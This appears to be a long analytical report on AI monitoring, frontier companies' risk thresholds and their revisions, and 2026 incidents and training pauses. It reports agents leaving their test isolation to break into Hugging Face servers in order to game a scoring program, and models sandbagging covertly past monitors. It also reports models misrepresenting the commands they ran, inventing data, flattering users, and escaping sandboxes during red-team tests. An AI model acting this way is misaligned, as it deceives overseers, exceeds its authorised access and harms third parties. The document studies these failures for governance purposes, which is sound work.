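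Doctors' own performance may change too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If using AI did weaken doctors' performance without it, switching off a faulty program would not by itself restore the earlier standard of care. To be able to stop using the program safely, a hospital would have to keep its doctors practised at working without it.

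### What operators can and cannot monitor

Waymo is unusually well placed to monitor its product because it owns the cars, writes the software and collects the data. Many operators of AI have none of these advantages. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), describes the difficulties of monitoring. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 with some 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. The report concentrates on generative AI.

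They divide monitoring into six kinds:

| What the operator monitors | What it wants to know |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and consistent |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand the system and get good results from it |
| Security | Whether attackers can break or misuse it |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and standards |
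| Large-scale impacts | Whether its wider effects are good for people |

Software companies have long used automated tools to test and monitor their products, but Rao and colleagues say these cover only a small part of what advanced AI needs. For functionality, the experts mostly wanted better ways to measure it, since what to measure depends on the use. For compliance, they were less sure what to measure. Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean researchers have neglected them. The Polish colonoscopy result and the remote assistant's mistake in Austin suggest this would be a serious gap.

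Every kind of monitoring is harder because the company that develops a model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds a product on it may each see only part of what happens. A developer can inspect its model but may never learn what happened to the patients, and the hospital that knows may be unable to inspect the model. Sharing logs would help, but they may contain private information that the companies cannot legally pass on. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employers cannot see.

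Even when someone notices a fault, there may be no agreed place to report it. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and one workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with news coverage, even though crash reporting was mandatory and the company was already tracking the problem. Other participants said it was unclear what an operator should do after detecting an anomaly, but a measurement serves as a performance limit only if the operator is required to respond to it.

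These findings record what practitioners said and wrote, so they cannot show how often monitoring fails or which gap does the most harm. Some of the problems are likely to ease as regulators agree on definitions and companies share more data, but others come from the technology itself. Generative models can give different answers to the same request, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. Rao and colleagues also cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use.

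## Written risk thresholds at frontier AI companies and how they were revised

Waymo can limit its cars to certain roads and weather. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can do little of this, because people ask their models for help with almost anything. They instead set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said its model must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

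### From a stated ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

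Nobody can safely test that directly, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on its flagship model, describes a test of 322 questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. On this test, 36 human virologists averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set its mark at 31 per cent, roughly the 80th percentile among experts, and Astra scored 56 per cent. On 108 questions about laboratory protocols, the mark was 54 per cent and Astra scored 41 per cent. Astra exceeded three of the four marks for this threshold, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

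An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the marks along with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. A model rated High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development, because it could do serious harm before any customer uses it.

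### A limit with no failure rate behind it

An engineer at a nuclear plant can calculate the pressure at which a vessel would burst and set a limit well below it. No one can set a limit on virology test scores this way, because nobody knows at what score the risk of an attack begins to rise. The 31 per cent mark is the level human experts reach, so it doesn't provide a safety margin in the engineering sense.

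The danger also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to build a weapon, how many can get past the safeguards, and what other obstacles they face. A record without incidents is weak evidence about any of these. If two serious attackers had tried to misuse a model and failed, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the next attacker's chance of success would still be 78 per cent.

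Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a way to get better results from the same model. A model might also underperform deliberately. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to do this covertly, their monitors often failed to detect it. The researchers concluded that they probably could not reliably catch a model that did this on its own.

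Some of the definitions use a fixed baseline, which NASA's foam assessments lacked. The biology threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and the AI research threshold compares it with OpenAI's researchers in 2024. Developers therefore can't make a dangerous model look ordinary by comparing it with the previous year's model.

### Eight changes

The table covers seven new versions of these documents and one change of practice. Several tightened the rules, and some tightened certain rules while loosening others. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

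| Date and company | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Critics' reading or main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic | Each ASL tied a group of abilities to a group of safeguards | Separate lists of abilities and safeguards, with written reports on both | A year's experience showed a need for flexibility | Vaguer descriptions replaced some precise tests |
| February 2025, Google DeepMind | General protections for each "critical capability level" | A recommended level of security for each, and an approach to models that deceive their operators | Further work with outside experts | The company may adopt some protections only if rivals do |
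| March 2025, Anthropic | Unclear which abilities needed more than ASL-3 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; the one for AI research split in two | Clarity | Anthropic had still not defined the stronger safeguards |
| April 2025, OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk; persuasion among the tracked risks | High models allowed with sufficient safeguards; a clause on competitors; persuasion dropped; AI self-improvement tracked separately | Experience, and a focus on the most severe harms | Rivals' behaviour can lower the standard |
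| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | A "minor revision" | It came eight days before the first model released under ASL-3 |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind | No level for manipulation; safety reviews before outside release | A level for harmful manipulation; reviews also cover some large internal uses | New research on manipulation and loss of control | Methods for measuring manipulation are immature |
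| February 2026, Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | No general promise to pause; regular risk reports, a public roadmap and outside review | A lone pause could leave the field to less careful developers | A broken promise |
| August 2026, OpenAI | Monitoring of the training runs judged riskiest | Monitoring of all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools | A security incident and Astra's abilities | The company changed its practice before its written rules |

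Anthropic's change of February 2026 attracted the most criticism. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of ability, and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

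Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. It argued for the change on the grounds that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections. That may be true, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. It did not claim to have found that powerful models were less dangerous than it had thought. It had learned about its competitors and governments, which bears on whether a pause would work but hardly on how the models might fail.

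The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added sections on risk reports and on how to choose outside reviewers, and the company kept both when it reached version 3.4 in July. Outsiders should therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic takes, but they have less of a rule to hold the company to.

Critics disagreed about how firm a promise Anthropic had made. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders believed the company had broken its commitments. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". If staff described it that way, people who relied on it had good reason to feel misled, whatever the merits of the new version.

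The smaller change of May 2025 looks worse in its timing. Anthropic described it as amending a footnote, but it narrowed the security standard just before the release of Claude Opus 4, when Anthropic first had to meet that standard. The change may have been a sensible correction, since protecting a company against its own skilled employees is extremely hard. A reviewer would still want to know whether new evidence or the approaching deadline prompted it.

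### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Before April 2025, OpenAI's rule was to release a model only if it scored "medium" risk or below after OpenAI had added safeguards. This allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities if the safeguards suppressed them, so headlines about the April revision were partly misleading. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. OpenAI came to regard repeating the ability tests on a protected model as a flawed way to check its safeguards, and now assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably a better method, but outsiders could more easily check whether a model scored "medium or below" than whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

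The clause on competitors loosens the requirements more seriously. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

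A reasonable argument for the clause is that if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict refusal by OpenAI inconveniences honest users and stops few attacks. But the clause replaces a fixed baseline with whatever the least careful competitor has done, and OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has grown. Two companies with such clauses could each cite the other to justify weaker safeguards, although the requirement to stay more protective limits how far that could go. OpenAI did not rely on the clause when it explained why it was releasing Astra.

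Companies can read similar evidence in opposite ways, as they did with persuasion. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework because it did not fit the new criteria for severe harm and, in the company's view, mostly needed a response from society. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on LessWrong, objects that society could not cope with the extreme persuasive ability described in OpenAI's original Critical threshold, and that such frameworks exist to track dangers early. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

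### What the text commits OpenAI to

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Sam Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what each clause of the April 2025 framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of known AI risks, encourages the release of models they class as having medium capability for severe harm, and lets the chief executive release more dangerous ones.

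The framework's appendix supports the last point. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, can act without the group's participation, and make "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board "may" reverse those decisions, but neither it nor its safety committee is required to review each release. The leaders can change the framework itself by the same process. The NASA administrator had similar power in 2006, when he launched a shuttle over the objections of his chief engineer and head of safety, but unlike them, he had no commercial interest in the vehicle he was approving.

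The paper's title overstates its findings about how the company behaves. A rule that executives can override may still influence them, because they have to override it knowingly and in front of colleagues. We can check whether this one did by looking at what happened when OpenAI first reached its highest threshold.

### The Critical threshold in use

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. To reach the higher threshold, Critical, a model must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met this threshold. By 1 September it had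 concluded that Astra did, and it began releasing the model on 3 September.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a protected browser and, separately, took full control of a protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

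This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though it covers fewer targets than the "many" critical systems in the definition. OpenAI seems to have treated the doubt as a reason for caution. It also tightened controls when it could say only that it had not ruled the ability out, which puts the burden of proof on showing that the ability is absent, as a cautious regulator would want.

The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is weaker. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance should be much lower, because the test used unusually difficult requests and left out other safeguards, such as software that scans conversations for misuse. OpenAI also limited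 the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

Other tests examined whether Astra would attack systems without permission. In trials that tempted the models to cheat, Astra's predecessor tried to break into off-limits systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. A week after the release, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

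It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In August the company listed stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. If that list counts as the Critical standard, OpenAI complied. But the published framework describes detailed security requirements only for High models, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have revised it before releasing Astra.

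In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun the rewrite. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to set down its new practices. On 5 November, it released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

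The threshold did affect OpenAI's actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted access and told the White House. But within four weeks, OpenAI both wrote the Critical standard, with a Critical model already waiting, and judged that it had met that standard. It also had a commercial reason to finish quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI saw sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue. Rules written in advance are supposed to prevent companies from setting standards under this kind of pressure.

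### Learning or normalised deviance?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the process Diane Vaughan described at NASA. They compare these companies with the organisations behind the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX. They find four factors in each case: pressure to produce, false confidence from earlier success, information that did not reach the people who could act on it, and weakening independent oversight. They think all four are present in AI development at once.

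Their case is strongest on oversight. Companies define the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what to do about the results, which resembles how Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's certification work. Their claim that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution is much less well supported. Three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, before any of these companies had published a threshold. The written rules also put the burden on those who want to release a model, and OpenAI applied them that way when it first had doubts about Astra.

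Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the resignations of safety researchers and the loosening of company policies are consistent with normalised deviance, but "they are also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, whereas if they are normalising deviance, revisions should follow competitive events and the rules should become more permissive over time.

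The eight changes give a mixed result on this test. OpenAI's tightening in August 2026 clearly followed safety evidence, since it came after an incident and alarming test results. The thresholds that Anthropic added in March 2025 and Google DeepMind added in September 2025 also look like learning. But OpenAI's new clause concerned competitors, Anthropic cited competitors as its reason for ending its pause, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before a launch. The clearest tightenings were therefore associated with safety research and incidents, and the clearest loosenings with competitors and deadlines, which is roughly what someone worried about normalised deviance would expect.

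However, eight changes are too few to settle the matter, and competitive events are so frequent that their timing is a poor guide. Suppose rivals release an important model once a month on average, at random times. About 63 per cent of dates would then fall within a month after a release, and chance alone would place at least seven of the eight changes that close to one about 14 per cent of the time.

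The two explanations also overlap. Learning that rivals won't pause helps a company judge whether its own pause would reduce risk. A company can also make a justified loosening at a convenient moment. The stated reasons come from the companies themselves, which have a strong incentive to describe a concession to competition as a lesson from experience. Dated internal records would be much better evidence, especially if they showed that staff had proposed a change before the competitive pressure arose or had objected to it afterwards.

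Barkett and colleagues recommend safeguards that would help in either case. They want each new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety, and the people who can halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to public release. This process follows the first recommendation better than the second, because OpenAI's staff and board still control the result.

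### What the law requires when a company changes its limits

Until recently, a company could rewrite its thresholds without telling anyone why. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to keep a written safety framework and assess at least once a year whether it is still adequate. When they change the framework, they must record what they changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days. Signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

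California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A false statement about compliance can bring a fine. If developers make a material change to the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. New York lawmakers amended the state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to follow California's law closely.

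These laws address part of the criticism by Coggins and colleagues, since a company that ignores its published framework may now be breaking the law. But a company can still loosen the framework first, because neither California nor the EU code requires it to wait for a regulator's approval. By contrast, the operator of an American nuclear plant must persuade the regulator before keeping a generator out of service for longer.

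OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific regulatory obligations, so some promises in the Preparedness Framework may carry no legal weight. The governance document covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code requires companies to assess, so regulation has brought back, in some form, a subject that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework.

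Disclosure alone does not reduce the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 OpenAI called for leading developers to adopt common thresholds and to prove that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies would not lose business to careless ones. Common thresholds would remove much of Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pause, provided the least careful developers also accepted them and someone outside the companies could check compliance.

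## Incidents, pauses and restarts at frontier AI companies

A capability threshold helps only with dangers the developer has thought to test for. Before each of OpenAI's two best-documented incidents, some staff noticed odd behaviour in a model, but the company did not treat it as a reason to stop.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, reinforced their anger and doubts, and encouraged them to act on impulse.

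OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why managers released the update despite concerns from some of the expert testers who chat with each new model before launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Managers gave these results more weight than the testers' comments that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers worried mainly about the model's tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

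The user trial was a poor way to find this fault, because people often enjoy being agreed with and could rate a more sycophantic model higher. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so OpenAI was using people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether it was ready. Several other changes had each looked beneficial, but the company thinks that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

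A small trial is also unlikely to reveal rare harm. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If a fault seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would have about a 10 per cent chance of including anyone harmed, while a release to all 500 million could harm 5,000.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Few operators of dangerous machines can reverse a mistake so quickly, but OpenAI could not undo any bad advice the model had already given.

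OpenAI then changed its release rule. Deception, unreliability, invented facts and personality problems could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. The company also added tests for sycophancy and planned early trials with volunteers. The new rule puts more of the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model. But OpenAI did not say how much concern would be enough to block a launch, or whose objection would count, so managers could still overrule testers in similar circumstances.

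### Four warnings before OpenAI stopped its tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were working as *agents*, meaning they could use software tools as well as answer questions. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they instead communicated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

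OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

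OpenAI staff had seen signs of this behaviour for almost two months.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's observation did not alert the leaders who handled the July outage to the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
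| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents, which put an internal service out of action | Security staff opened an incident, closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it connected them to the attack |

The on-call staff in June had some excuse, because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce suspicious activity and would never finish if staff halted it at every alert. But many of the agents were meant to be isolated from one another, so the message board broke the conditions of the test even if the messages on it looked harmless.

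In July, staff treated the outage mainly as a fault in one piece of infrastructure. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July. The repair removed one way of communicating but did not make the agents less likely to look for a new one. NASA had done something similar in 1983, when the orbiter's managers repaired tiles and closed the record of a foam strike without changing the foam.

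OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company's technical report, as quoted by Axios, uses the weaker wording "could have".

### When outsiders found out

The main break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the company announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found they had already been cancelled. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the main break-in to discover its role, then disclosed it publicly the next day.

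OpenAI took longer to notify other organisations. In late September it disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several American government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though it did not consider any of this a breach. By 23 October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

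OpenAI asked the independent researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The researchers took no payment and had about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning. METR (2026) received a fuller set of these records in mid-August, after pointing out gaps in what it had. The outside evidence of what the agents did that week is therefore good, but the account of why staff did not stop them in May or June comes from OpenAI. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, by contrast, examined NASA's management as closely as the foam strike that damaged the shuttle.

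### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026. The table compares OpenAI's three stops with a delay Anthropic announced in November. *Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for particular results, and *pre-training* is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
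|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that the coming Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools; two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run, for longer | Some research under stronger controls, and smaller training runs | New security requirements, applied to one workload at a time; more evidence of good behaviour before the largest run |
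| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Products already released | Tests of the defences, and repairs to the flaws they revealed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | One public release | Development of later versions | Meeting the company's safety criteria |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted stronger safeguards for its next generation of models | Pre-training of the next flagship model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Enough progress on security by January |

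The August stop was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two-week pause applied only to training models intended for release, so it would not have covered the model that had driven the attack, which was not intended for release. OpenAI separately locked that model away and restricted research runs.

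Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause mattered less than whether a company took "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By that measure, the hold on OpenAI's largest run was the most important part of its pause, because lifting the hold depended on evidence rather than a set date. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

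Anthropic's pauses that summer were narrower. TechFeed reports that the company checked 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found that in six of them its models had reached the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. One model continued its task even after concluding that the systems were probably real. Gioino (2026) points out in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models were running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. In August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In November it reported stricter rules for testing, including a temporary halt to some tests that gave models internet access.

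OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI later said that it had delayed the model to have more time to meet its safety criteria. Shelving the model protected customers but did nothing about the risk inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack had originated. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The fairest check on that decision would be to run both versions through the tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly.

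Anthropic's November delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and monitoring, and said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause earlier that year, so it was not obliged to delay. It also decides for itself whether security has improved enough.

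### The evidence for restarting in October

OpenAI handled the September incident much better than the warnings of May and June. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's monitoring system detected the model's connection to the outside. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models for the second time in three months.

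During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded in several ways. Some escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Engineers repaired these flaws and cut the models off from the internet, and training resumed on 1 October. The public learned of the restart three weeks later.

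This check was more thorough than the one in July, when staff repaired a service and carried on. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI concluded that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That does not rule out routes that take some effort, and the July agents had kept working on hard problems for days.

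A test that finds many flaws is also hard to interpret. Each repair makes the system safer, but finding many flaws suggests that others remain. One way to estimate how many is to have two teams search independently. Suppose each finds 20 flaws, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 40. Together the teams have found 30, leaving about ten. If both teams used similar AI models, they would tend to overlook the same flaws, and the true number left would be higher.

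Outside reviewers had not confirmed the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified this. Unlike the operator of a nuclear plant that has crossed a safety limit, OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to restart.

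### Making it easier to stop

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its rules for how staff respond to alarms. In June, on-call staff had let a test continue without being sure what the agents were doing. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

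In November the company described a central system, Control Room, that can halt a model's work anywhere in its research systems within 35 seconds. The monitor can trigger a stop without human input. If Control Room breaks down, the models it covers cannot run until it is working again. Nuclear engineers use the same principle when they design equipment to shut down a reactor if the equipment loses power. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

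These improvements are substantial but expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If a year passes without a serious alarm, managers may question whether they still need to spend so much.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree not to develop models beyond a common level of ability until they can monitor such models better. A shared stop would make waiting less of a disadvantage for any one company, but the companies would first need a common measure of ability. One of his suggestions is a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame explains that this score depends on the data each company uses, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the score.

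### Sorting tens of thousands of incidents

By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had got past monitors or other safeguards. Mother Jones takes the figure from an Axios report based on unnamed sources, who said most cases were not public and had caused no known harm. OpenAI had publicly described six cases, including models covering up mistakes or inventing data.

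The total number of incidents is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A company that extends its monitoring will record more incidents even if its models behave no worse. One fault in training can also produce thousands of similar records. Companies need to know how many different causes the incidents have and which of those causes could lead to serious harm.

METR has called on companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to conduct the investigations, or at least review them.

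Suppose a company has 30,000 records, of which 30 are serious. At an hour per record, one person would need roughly 17 years of full-time work to read them all. The company therefore uses software that flags 95 per cent of the serious records and 5 per cent of the others. It flags about 1,530 records, which one person could read in a year. Only about one in 54 of those is serious, so the reader has to stay alert through many false alarms. The software also has a 79 per cent chance of missing at least one serious incident.

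The company could check the discarded records by reading a random sample, but finding nothing serious in 3,000 of them would hardly narrow the estimate of how many serious incidents they contain. The rule of three would still allow for one in every 1,000 records, or almost 30 among all those discarded.

Real review software may do worse than this. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, called the AI tools used to examine the agents' records after the Hugging Face attack "super, super unreliable". Greenblatt also found that in more than 7 per cent of the records, agents had deliberately misrepresented which command they had run. The examples the investigators saw were tests and easy to spot, but a reviewer can't assume the same of later ones.

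Reviewers could rank incidents by how close they came to an accident rather than by the harm they did, as the nuclear regulator does with precursors. The message board that staff saw in May had hurt nobody, but agents that were supposed to be isolated were already communicating and reaching the internet, so it would have ranked well above an invented figure in a report. Turning the ranking into a probability would be hard, because nobody knows how often these safeguards fail, and agents that share what they learn can defeat several at once.

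### Complacency or missing precautions?

Months before the Hugging Face attack, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had argued that AI companies were normalising deviance (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). He argued that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker hides instructions in the text they read, yet companies let their output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". They end up treating the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

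The argument is especially strong where there is an attacker, because the rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. If an agent handles 10,000 emails that contain no hidden instructions, its clean record is almost no evidence of how it would handle the first email that contains them. An attacker can also wait until a company has given its agents more access. Rehberger's claim about how companies behave needs more support, such as records showing that they reduced human checks after periods without incidents and didn't measure whether their agents had become more reliable.

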